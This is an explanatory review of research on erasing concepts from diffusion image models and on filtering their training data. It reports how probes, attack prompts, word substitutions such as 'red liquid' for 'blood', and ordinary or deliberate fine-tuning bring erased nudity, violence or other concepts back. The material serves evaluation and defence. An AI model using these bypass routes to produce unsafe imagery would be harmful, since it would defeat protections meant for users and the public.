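An edited model that rarely produces pictures of an unwanted concept may have lost the ability to draw it, or may only avoid drawing it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments to distinguish these cases. The paper notes that a model produces a coherent picture even when the prompt is a string of random letters, so a coherent picture of something else doesn't prove that the concept is gone.

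### Avoidance and removal

An edit that works by avoidance changes how the prompt guides the denoiser, so the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the denoiser could still draw it if something else guided it there. Removal, whereas avoidance leaves that ability in place, makes the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. The prompt may still push towards the concept, but the model produces the nearest thing it can still draw.

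Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each time erasing one of ten objects (such as a church or a golf ball) or one of three artists' styles. The methods included UCE, which changes the model's weights by formula, and both versions of ESD, which retrains them. RECE applies a formula repeatedly, each time removing inputs that still bring the concept back. STEREO alternates between searching for such inputs and fine-tuning the model further.

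The last two methods aim at the ability itself. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the model's error on pictures of the concept goes up. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

new weight = old weight − 1.75 × (fine-tuned weight − old weight)

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.54, the edited weight is 0.50 − 1.75 × 0.04 = 0.43.

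The researchers then probed the edited models by using a computer to search for inputs that bring the concept back, giving the models incomplete pictures to finish, and adding randomness during generation. They also tracked what each model drew in place of the concept as the erasure got stronger. The published version, presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, adds a probe in which an outside classifier steers the picture towards the concept.

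### What the probes brought back

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column shows how often it recognised things the model was supposed to keep. All figures cover only the ten objects. For comparison, the classifier recognised the objects in 78% of the unedited model's pictures.

| Method | Plain prompts | Strongest input search | Second input search | Unfinished picture | Added randomness | Unrelated concepts |
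|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

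All seven methods look successful on plain prompts. But under the strongest search, the model edited with UCE drew the object almost as often as the unedited model, so UCE had left the ability nearly intact. The model edited with gradient ascent drew the object 0.6% of the time under the same search.

The strongest search uses example pictures of the concept, so it might supply the missing knowledge instead of uncovering it. But the same search recovered almost nothing from the gradient-ascent models, which means the pictures alone can't explain UCE's 71.2%.

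The replacement pictures fit the same division. As the erasure got stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent substitute, while ESD produced varied pictures, closer to what the model generates without a prompt. Lu and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because a model that avoids a concept can also produce one consistent substitute.

### Why removal damages other concepts

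Gradient ascent resisted the strongest search but lowered recognition of unrelated concepts to 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Across the table, the strongest search recovered the object in 32 to 71% of pictures for the four methods that kept recognition of unrelated concepts above 70%, while the three methods that kept recovery below 7% scored 60% or less on unrelated concepts.

A likely reason is that concepts share weights, so making pictures of churches improbable also affects other buildings, whereas UCE and ESD-x mostly redirect the prompt. Lu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation as a possibility.

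Part of the effect may be general damage to the model. Gradient ascent is known to ruin a model if it runs for long, so Lu and colleagues stopped it after 60 steps at most. A model that draws everything worse will also draw the erased object worse, and this alone would lower its score under every probe. Recognition still fell much more for the erased objects (about 77 percentage points) than for the others (about 26).

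It's also unclear how much a perfect erasure should remove. Lu and colleagues ask whether a developer who erases Van Gogh's style should also want to erase the styles of related painters such as Edvard Munch. Their study doesn't cover abstract concepts such as violence, for which this boundary would be even harder to draw.

### Passing one probe and failing another

Models edited with RECE produced the erased object in 7.2% of pictures under one input search but in 58.2% under the other. With STEREO, both rates were below 7%, yet the object appeared 21.2% of the time when the edited model finished pictures that the original model had half made. Models edited with task vectors resisted the searches, but when the researchers covered part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, such a model continued the painting recognisably in the gap. Models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO sometimes produced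 a church again when randomness was added, even after both searches had failed.

Some of this randomness also occurs in ordinary use, because programs for Stable Diffusion let users choose whether to add no noise during generation or a little at each step. Adding a little at each step raised recognition of the erased object from near zero to between 13 and 20% for UCE and the two versions of ESD. The figures in the table are higher because the probe adds more noise and keeps the best of 24 pictures.

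*VisualErase* tested edited models with six attacks that search for prompts or input vectors and a seventh that uses no text. The seventh works backwards from existing pictures to see whether the model can still generate the concept.

| Share of cases in which the text-free probe recovered the concept | Unedited model | ESD | STEREO | *VisualErase* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 76% | 60% | 46% | 0% |
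| Taylor Swift's face | 100% | 96% | 94% | 6% |
| Nudity | 42.4% | 39.0% | 47.5% | 0% |

STEREO had kept the success rate of all six text-based attacks at 4% or less. In the probe, which uses no text, its edit made almost no difference to faces or nudity. The probe may overstate what the weights retain, because it starts from noise computed from a real picture, and that noise may still contain some information about the picture.

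The method in *VisualErase* trains on pairs of pictures. One picture shows the concept, and the other is an edited counterpart without it, such as the same person with clothes on. A noisy picture is a mixture of a clean picture and noise:

noisy value = α × clean value + σ × noise

The method calculates which noise prediction would lead from the noisy original to the clean counterpart:

target = (noisy value − α × counterpart value) / σ

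Suppose that α is 0.8, σ is 0.6, the clean value is 1.0 and the noise is 0.2. The noisy value is then 0.92. If the counterpart's value is 0.5, the target is (0.92 − 0.40) / 0.6, or about 0.87. If a denoiser predicts 0.87, removing that noise gives a clean value of about 0.5, so the picture moves towards the version without the concept.

The program trains the denoiser towards this target both with the prompt and without any prompt. Training without a prompt matters more. The text-free probe still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases when the researchers trained only the prompted prediction, but in 2% when they trained only the unprompted one. This supports the idea that methods like ESD, which sets a target only for the prompted prediction, mostly teach the model to avoid the concept.

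Training both predictions worsened FID from 14.0 to 22.0. Adding a term that keeps the model's predictions for the edited counterparts close to the original model's brought FID back to 14.7. Strong resistance here didn't require heavy damage to other content, although FID and the CLIP score may miss losses that a test on specific objects would detect. The researchers developed the text-free probe themselves, so the method still needs testing against attacks developed by others. None of the seven attacks changes the model's weights.

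### Robustness to attack prompts for nudity, violence and horror

Chen and colleagues measured what share of the unedited model's unsafe images each of 13 methods eliminated. The next table shows some of the results, with each model edited for one theme at a time. The ordinary prompts come from I2P, and an automated tool wrote the attack prompts.

| Method | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, attack prompts | Violence, attack prompts | Horror, attack prompts |
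|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 83.1% | 6.0% | 51.0% | 36.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 67.2% | 3.0% | 52.0% | 28.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 97.0% | 93.9% | 99.96% | 90.5% |
| ESD-u | 64.0% | 44.3% | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| UCE | 64.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 33.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 72.1% | 92.1% | 99.7% | 83.6% |

Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum preset did best in every column, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off. AdvUnlearn was the most robust of the methods that change the weights. It generates attack prompts during training and adjusts the text encoder to withstand them, which probably explains why it did better on attack prompts than on ordinary ones. Its training took about ten hours, compared with under seven minutes for ESD-u.

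Most methods that change the weights did worst on horror. Chen and colleagues say this is because a picture can be frightening through its mood or symbols without containing any particular object. Some methods also did poorly when they had to erase 14 keywords covering all three themes at once. ESD-u eliminated only 5.4% of unsafe images and UCE 26.1%, while AdvUnlearn still eliminated 70.6%.

AdvUnlearn's robustness depends on the kind of attack. In the *VisualErase* tests, five attacks that search for wording recovered Van Gogh's style from it in at most 2% of cases. An attack that learns a new input vector succeeded in 44%, and the text-free probe in 68%.

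TEA, the method by Farashah and colleagues that retrains only the text encoder, gets similar robustness to attack prompts from about five seconds of training. It uses 250 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt describes a nude and the other a similar scene without nudity. A small network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the encoder's output which kind of prompt it came from. The encoder trains to make this impossible while keeping its output for the safe prompts close to the original. Farashah and colleagues justify the approach with a bound:

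risk on unwanted prompts ≤ risk on safe prompts + d / 2

The risk is the probability that the picture shows the concept. To calculate d, a classifier is chosen that best separates the encoder's outputs for unwanted prompts from its outputs for safe ones, and d is twice the difference between the shares it flags in each group. If the classifier flags 52% of the unwanted prompts and 49% of the safe ones, d is 0.06, and the risk on unwanted prompts is at most three percentage points higher than on safe ones. The bound covers prompts like those in the two groups, but an attacker's prompts may be unlike either.

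TEA also resisted attacks well in practice. Across three sets of attack prompts, the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 92.6% for the unedited model, 32.6% with ESD, 1.4% with AdvUnlearn and 1.1% with TEA. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA lowered the average rate from 42.8% to 7.5%.

These low rates can't mean that the concept was removed, because TEA leaves the denoiser unchanged, and the denoiser can still draw nudity. Farashah and colleagues consider only attackers who choose or optimise prompts. They explicitly exclude anyone who alters the weights, and leave resistance to relearning for future work. Excluding weight changes is reasonable for a hosted service, but users of open-weight models routinely fine-tune them, often without intending to undo the erasure.

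### Relearning by accident

*Erased but Recoverable* measured what such ordinary fine-tuning does. The researchers erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used DreamBooth for 200 training steps to teach the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs unrelated to the erased concept. The table shows how often the concept appeared on ordinary prompts before and after.

| Method | Gun, before | Gun, after | Nudity, before | Nudity, after |
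|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 44% | 50% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 28% | 54% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 2% | 30% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 6% |

The first measurement can be a poor predictor of later results. Co-Erasing, which uses example images as well as text, suppressed nudity almost completely at first, but after the model had learned the dog, the success rate of one prompt-searching attack rose from 12% to 84%.

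The fine-tuning method also matters. With LoRA adapters instead of DreamBooth, the rate for guns in the ESD model rose only to 6%. Most of the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images per test. A difference of one or two images therefore means little, but the jump from 2% to 24% is much larger than that.

### SHACE and ResAlign

*Erased but Recoverable* explains the return of the concept by looking at attention heads. Each attention layer divides its work among several heads, which compute separate mixtures of the input. Some heads hardly change when someone fine-tunes the original model. To find them, the researchers taught the model five harmless subjects, such as a cat and a backpack, with three fine-tuning methods. For each head they compared the main directions of its output before and after:

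similarity = |U₀ᵀU|² / r

U₀ and U contain the r = 8 main directions before and after fine-tuning. The squared bars mean squaring every entry of the product and adding up the results. If six of the eight directions stay the same and the other two turn at right angles to all the old ones, the similarity is 6/8 = 0.75. The researchers also checked whether the strength of each head's output stayed constant, and ranked the heads by a combination of both measures.

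After an edited model was fine-tuned, the outputs of its stable heads were closer to those of the original, unedited model than the outputs of other heads were. If part of the erasure sits in the stable heads, later training may therefore undo it. To prevent this, SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure) freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure, so that the edit has to go into other weights. SHACE uses the same reversed guidance as ESD for its training target, but combines several prompts and also uses example images.

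SHACE held up well, with guns appearing in 6% of images after the dog training. Tripling the training steps raised this only to 8%. The rate was 4% with two fine-tuning methods that weren't used to choose the heads. The edited model also learned the dog as well as the unedited one did, so SHACE doesn't work by making the model harder to train.

The evidence supports the method more strongly than the explanation. With no heads frozen, the rate for guns rose from 0% to 34%. Freezing 30 random heads, or even the 30 least stable ones, kept it at 4%, slightly below the rate with the stable heads frozen. Freezing the stable heads was clearly better only under one prompt-searching attack, where the final rate was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. Most of that gap existed before the dog training, when the rates were 10%, 34% and 28% respectively. Limiting which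 weights the edit may change seems to help whichever heads the developer freezes.

ResAlign, a method from 2025, prepares for later fine-tuning by simulating it during erasure. Running a full round of fine-tuning after every training step would take too long, so it uses a mathematical shortcut called a Moreau envelope. If θ stands for the current weights, the shortcut looks for nearby weights θ′ that minimise

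error on the new data + |θ′ − θ|² / (2γ)

The second term keeps θ′ close to θ, and γ sets how far θ′ may move. ResAlign then adjusts the weights so that the concept stays suppressed after the simulated change, and repeats this for different fine-tuning settings.

*Erased but Recoverable* argues that ResAlign may cope less well with kinds of fine-tuning it didn't simulate. ResAlign's rate for guns rose from 4% to 12% and 14% under the two fine-tuning methods that it hadn't simulated and that SHACE hadn't used to choose heads. In one attack test for nudity, ResAlign stayed at 38% after the dog training, while SHACE rose from 14% to 26%, still below ResAlign's rate.

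Both methods address fine-tuning on unrelated material. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that SHACE gives no general guarantee against training on the erased concept itself. A model treated with SHACE learned the dog from four pictures, so it could presumably learn a forbidden subject in the same way.

### Relearning on purpose

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) retrained models edited with ESD and UCE to try to bring back an erased concept. They compared two kinds of retraining, one that reverses the logic of the erasure and one that teaches the concept from example pictures. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over ten objects.

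| Method | Original model | After erasure | After reverse training | After training on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Reverse training fully restored the erased objects in the ESD models. In a timed test on one object, each kind of retraining took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The recovery contradicts the ESD paper's claim that erasure is permanent.

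Some results behind the averages are odd. After erasure with UCE, 68.5% of golf balls were still recognisable, and training on examples then lowered this to 15%. For artists' styles, some similarity scores after retraining were several times higher than the original model's, so the scores can't simply measure how much of the old style returned.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the two methods suppress a concept without eliminating it. The speed of the recovery fits that view but doesn't establish it, because fine-tuning can also teach a model new concepts. It is also unclear from their description of reverse training whether the original model supplied part of the training signal. If it did, the edited model could have relearned the concept even if its weights had retained none of it. A stricter test would retrain a model that had never been trained on the object in the same way, and compare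 how quickly the two models learn to draw it.

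## Training image models on filtered data: Stable Diffusion 2 and a controlled experiment

The erasure methods described so far start from a model that has already learned the unwanted material. Data filtering removes that material from the training set before the model can learn it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* argues for strict filtering because a developer can always teach a model more later, but making it forget something is much harder.

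### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Before training, OpenAI used its own classifiers to find sexual and graphically violent images in the collection. It started each classifier with a few hundred labelled examples, then added more. People labelled images that the classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless, and training on these labels reduced false alarms. OpenAI also searched the whole collection for images similar to the violating ones that the classifier tended to miss, so that these could be labelled too.

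OpenAI set the final threshold to catch as many rule-breaking images as possible, accepting many false alarms. The filter removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images did not break any rules.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full collection and one on the filtered one. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and violent content, but it also showed a new bias. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that the filter had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. It suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that the classifiers might also have been biased. If the two words had been equally common before filtering,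 the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. That is too small a change to explain the "a ceo" results, so the filter probably removed a much larger share of women from some kinds of picture, or the model exaggerated the imbalance.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more influence in training. In its example, a collection of pictures is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, so two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting the training error on each dog picture twice restores the balance, as if each one appeared twice in the collection.

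To avoid choosing such groups by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. It converted the guess into a weighting factor:

factor = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered collection and 1/3 of the filtered one. The probability that a dog picture came from the unfiltered collection is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, so its factor is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The factor for a cat picture is 0.75, so dogs count twice as much as cats. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple, because one that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving image the same factor and correct nothing. With the new factors, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values.

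OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the collection, because earlier models sometimes reproduced training images that appeared many times in slightly different forms. When prompted with 50,000 captions from the training set, the new model no longer reproduced any training images, and people slightly preferred its pictures. Filtering may work so well here because a model memorises a picture by training on nearly the same picture repeatedly, whereas it can learn to draw a body or a wound from many loosely related pictures.

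For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. But an early version of the model could still make sexual images, and people could get around prompt checks by substituting harmless words for forbidden ones, such as "red liquid" for "blood". OpenAI therefore added refusals by ChatGPT, checks on prompts and finished pictures, and run-time steering.

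### Thresholds in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. It trained the model on part of LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images from the internet, after filtering out pornography. The filter used a classifier from LAION, the organisation behind the collection, that estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. At that threshold, the filter removed any image that the classifier rated at least 10% likely to be unsafe.

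The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told users an open model could not contain both children and pornography. Some users called the filtering censorship. They also complained that the model was worse at drawing celebrities and imitating artists, but the filter did not cause those changes, which Mostaque said came from the way the new version encoded its data (Fortune, 2022).

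The filter did affect pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that it drastically reduced the number of people in the training set, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. Within weeks the company released version 2.1, which it had fine-tuned from version 2.0 with a looser threshold. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue entry for the main version, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, for the smaller-format one, give the settings:

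| Model | Training | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | From scratch | 0.1 |
| 2.1 | 55,000 further steps, then another 155,000 | 0.1, then 0.98 |
| 2.1-base | 220,000 further steps | 0.98 |

A beach photograph with a score of 0.3 would fail the first threshold but pass the second, 0.98, which removes only images that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands in version 2.1. The looser threshold probably helped, but version 2.1 also had more training than 2.0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

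The strict threshold also failed to prevent nudity, which version 2.0 still produced more often than the fine-tuned ESD model did.

### Did filtering deform the bodies in Stable Diffusion 3?

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024, and users soon posted many of its pictures of mangled hands and upside-down bodies on forums. The next day, PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that some users blamed the company's censorship. Justin Maier, the head of Civitai, a site for sharing modified models, also blamed its concern for safety. He had earlier said that filtering out adult images had made an older version, Stable Diffusion XL, worse at generating bodies.

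This explanation is only conjecture. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* notes that Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data, but the reporter did not know whether the filter had caused the deformities, and the company did not comment. Stability AI's *License Update* later attributed the problems mainly to body poses and words that were too rare in the training set, and did not mention the filter. A filter could have made those poses rare, but they may have been rare to begin with.

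*Fine Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Correcting Anomalous Images* (2024) describes further training of Stable Diffusion 3 on pictures of people made with DALL·E. In the example shown, the original model drew a distorted figure and the fine-tuned model drew a normal one. The training worked best with pictures of one large figure against a simple background. This suggests that the model could draw bodies once it had suitable examples, but it doesn't explain why the model had lacked them. Finding out would require training two copies of the model that differ only in the filter.

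### A controlled experiment

In *No Safe Dose* (May 2026), Friedrich and colleagues made that kind of comparison with a different model, to study safety rather than anatomy. They trained an image generator with 1.2 billion weights from scratch several times, varying only the training images.

The images came from three public collections of AI-generated pictures, about 7.9 million in total. LlavaGuard, a model that checks images against nine categories of harm, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. The categories include nudity, violence, weapons, self-harm and disasters. For the cleanest training set, Friedrich and colleagues removed all the flagged images. To raise the unsafe share above 1.2%, they repeated flagged images in the full collection or put all the flagged images into a smaller one.

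Each finished model then drew one picture for each of 10,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 1,000 were safe and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they were likely to draw out unsafe pictures. LlavaGuard judged the results:

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, with repeats | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
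| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| About 8 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |

Models trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe outputs, but only on adversarial prompts. On safe prompts, the rate of unsafe outputs stayed near 1%, about the judge's error rate, so people who ask for ordinary pictures would notice no difference between the models.

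The paper describes 20.6% as a 17-fold amplification of the 1.2% in the training data. This comparison means little, because nine in ten prompts were adversarial and the model trained without flagged images already reached 16.6%. A more useful comparison is on adversarial prompts, where cleaning the original collection lowered the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth.

Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a curve, in which p is the unsafe share in per cent:

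unsafe outputs = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The fraction is 0 when p = 0 and exactly one half when p = 1.2, which gives an output rate of 21.9%. When p = 9.6, the fraction is about 0.92, which gives 26.3%. The curve never exceeds 27.2%. It only describes seven results, but it shows why a lax filter achieves little. Reducing the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% lowered the output rate by 0.9 percentage points, while removing the last 1.2% lowered it by about four points.

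The choice of judge changed the rates but not the order of the models. For the model trained on no flagged images, the rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across LlavaGuard and three other judges. With all four judges, this model had the lowest rate, and the 5% model had a higher rate than the 1.2% model.

Training the same model again also gave somewhat different results, especially with the cleanest data. Over five training runs, the average rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% with no flagged images and from 21.6% to 22.0% when 1.2% of the images were flagged. Since the two ranges don't overlap, the benefit of filtering is unlikely to be due to chance. These averages may be slightly off, because the published grid of results has an identical first row and first column, probably through a copying error.

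### Proportion, number and repetition

The table also shows that the share of unsafe images in the training set matters more than their number. The models trained on eight million and one million images, with 1.2% unsafe in each set, had similar rates of 20.6% and 21.5%, although the larger set had eight times as many unsafe images. When the number of unsafe images stayed at 96,000 but their share rose from 1.2% to 9.6%, the rate rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The model trained on only 100,000 images did worse than its share of unsafe images would predict, perhaps because its training data was less varied.

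The training procedure makes this plausible. All the models trained for 100,000 steps, with 256 images in each batch. Whatever the size of the collection, a batch contains about three unsafe images if 1.2% of the collection is unsafe, and about 25 if 9.6% is.

But a model trained at 9.6% is also trained on more unsafe images in total, which could be the real cause of the higher rate. To check, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model with a share of 0.6% for twice as long. This doubled its exposure to unsafe images, but the rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share instead added 1.6 percentage points. The check used only one training run, but it supports the view that the share determines the rate.

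This means a filter that leaves the same small share behind should work about as well on eight million images as on one million. The experiment doesn't show whether the rule still holds for billions of images. It also covers only one type of model, though a version with three times as many weights gave nearly the same results.

### Which content responds to filtering

As the unsafe share of the training data rose from 0% to 9.6%, the share of generated pictures showing weapons or drugs rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%, even though that category made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe images, and its share of outputs rose from 2.7% to 5.1%. Violence made up only 14.3%, but its share of outputs rose from 5.0% to 7.1%. A developer with limited time would therefore do better to prioritize the categories that most affect outputs than the largest ones.

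Sexual content and nudity followed the share of unsafe training images most closely. Hate and self-harm showed no clear pattern. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on images of nudity or wounds to learn what they look like, whereas whether a scene is hateful depends on its context, which the prompt can supply. Most erasure methods that change the weights had similar trouble with horror.

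### The effect on picture quality

Filtering did not measurably lower quality. FID was 28.1 for the cleanest model and 27.9 for the model trained on the original collection, and the CLIP scores were 0.261 and 0.260. ImageReward scores, which predict how much people will like a picture, were also nearly the same.

These results are compatible with Stability AI's trouble generating people in version 2.0. Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2% of their images, while Stability AI's strict threshold removed so many wrongly flagged images that few images of people remained. Also, none of the three quality scores specifically measures whether bodies have the right shape. The experiment shows that a precise filter can do very little harm to image quality, but it can't show what went wrong in Stable Diffusion 3.

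### Unsafe pictures from a clean training set

The most surprising result is the 16.6% from the model trained without any flagged images. Friedrich and colleagues call this the floor, and trained more models to find its cause. They also varied the text encoder, which stays fixed while the rest of the model trains.

| Filter | Training images | Text encoder | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 7.85 million, AI-generated | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
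| All four judges | 6.69 million, AI-generated | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| LlavaGuard | 1.49 million, real photographs | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| LlavaGuard | 7.85 million, AI-generated | CLIP | 14.7% |
| LlavaGuard | 7.85 million, AI-generated | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images, which could explain the floor. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues kept an image only if all four judges called it safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images, but the rate fell only three points, to 13.6%. Missed images may still explain part of the floor, since at least two of the other three judges had flagged 1.0% of the images that LlavaGuard let through, and in the main experiment a similar share of unsafe images added about four points to the rate. But even the three-point drop is uncertain, because repeated training runs on the cleanest data differed by more than that.

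The floor also doesn't depend on AI-generated training images. With real photographs that LlavaGuard classified as safe, the rate rose to 23.1%. The photographs also had different captions and subjects, so it's unclear which difference caused the increase.

Some of the floor is probably false alarms. In one run, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the cleanest model's pictures a quarter of the way through the model's training, and 15.6% at the end. The half-trained model is unlikely to have learned more about violence or nudity than the finished one. LlavaGuard was probably reacting to malformed pictures, since Friedrich and colleagues found in another test that visual artifacts set it off. The finished model draws better, but LlavaGuard may still flag some of its adversarial pictures that show nothing harmful.

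### What the text encoder contributes

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP that its developers retrained to unlearn unsafe concepts, so that less of an unsafe prompt's meaning should reach the rest of the model. With filtered images, it lowered the rate of unsafe outputs to 9.6%, which was below the 14.7% for ordinary CLIP and below every result from repeated runs with T5-Gemma. The benefit adds to that of filtering, since the rate with SafeCLIP was 13.0% on the original collection. The original collection with T5-Gemma had a rate of 20.6%, so using both measures cut unsafe outputs by more than half. FID and the CLIP score were about the same with SafeCLIP as with CLIP.

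A developer has to choose the encoder before pretraining, because the rest of the model learns to work with its vectors. This dependence also makes it harder for a user to replace the encoder later. The protection may be weaker than it looks, because SafeCLIP's developers started from CLIP, so a model trained with SafeCLIP might also partly work with CLIP's vectors.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried to find the unsafe meaning inside T5-Gemma. They averaged the vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, and took the difference between the averages as an "unsafe direction". Then they removed the part of each prompt's vectors that pointed in this direction. If v is a vector and d the direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

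v − (v · d) d

For v = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the product v · d is 3 and the new vector is (0, 4). In the experiment, removing the component along d did not lower the rate, which was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. The unsafe meaning therefore doesn't lie along this one direction, though it could be spread over several.

### Recombining harmless parts

Friedrich and colleagues ruled out several other explanations and think that the part of the model that draws the picture combines things it learned from separate, harmless images. For example, a model trained on images of kitchen knives, frightened faces and red paint may be able to combine them into a picture of a stabbing. A filter that checks images one at a time can't prevent this, because none of the images is unsafe by itself. The "red liquid" trick with DALL·E 3 works in a similar way.

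The experiment supports this only indirectly, since Friedrich and colleagues did not remove particular harmless parts to see whether the matching unsafe pictures disappeared. But image models can recombine what they learn. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained image generators on portraits of people with blond hair and portraits of people with glasses, leaving out anyone who had both. The models could still draw blond people with glasses if the training set contained enough examples of each feature.

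Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that removing one component of a harmful combination from the training data gives only limited protection.

Chance also affects whether the cleanest model produces an unsafe picture for a given prompt. Friedrich and colleagues used the model to generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. For 57% of the prompts, none of the pictures were unsafe; for 40%, some were; and for 2%, all were. Someone who keeps trying the same prompt will therefore often get an unsafe picture eventually, so the rate for single pictures understates a persistent user's chance of getting one.

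### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers usually fine-tune an image model after pretraining to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 high-quality images, all of which the four judges considered safe. The rate of unsafe outputs rose in every model:

| Unsafe share in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
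| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 points |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 points |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 points |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 points |

After fine-tuning, the cleanest model was about as unsafe as the 5% model had been before. It still had the lowest rate of the four, but the gap between it and the model trained on the original collection shrank from 4.0 to 1.3 percentage points. SafeCLIP didn't prevent the increase. In a shorter round of fine-tuning, the rate rose from 9.2% to 18.6% with SafeCLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% with T5-Gemma.

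The fine-tuning images can't have taught the models unsafe content directly. Friedrich and colleagues think the models became better at generating images, so their output followed unsafe prompts more convincingly. If so, a low rate of unsafe images before fine-tuning partly reflects limited ability, and any later improvement in that ability will raise the rate.

Harmless fine-tuning can raise the unsafe rate even in a model whose training set contained no flagged images. A rise in a relearning test on an erased model, such as the one in which learning to draw a dog brought back erased guns, therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model had kept the knowledge.

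### Rising rates in newer models

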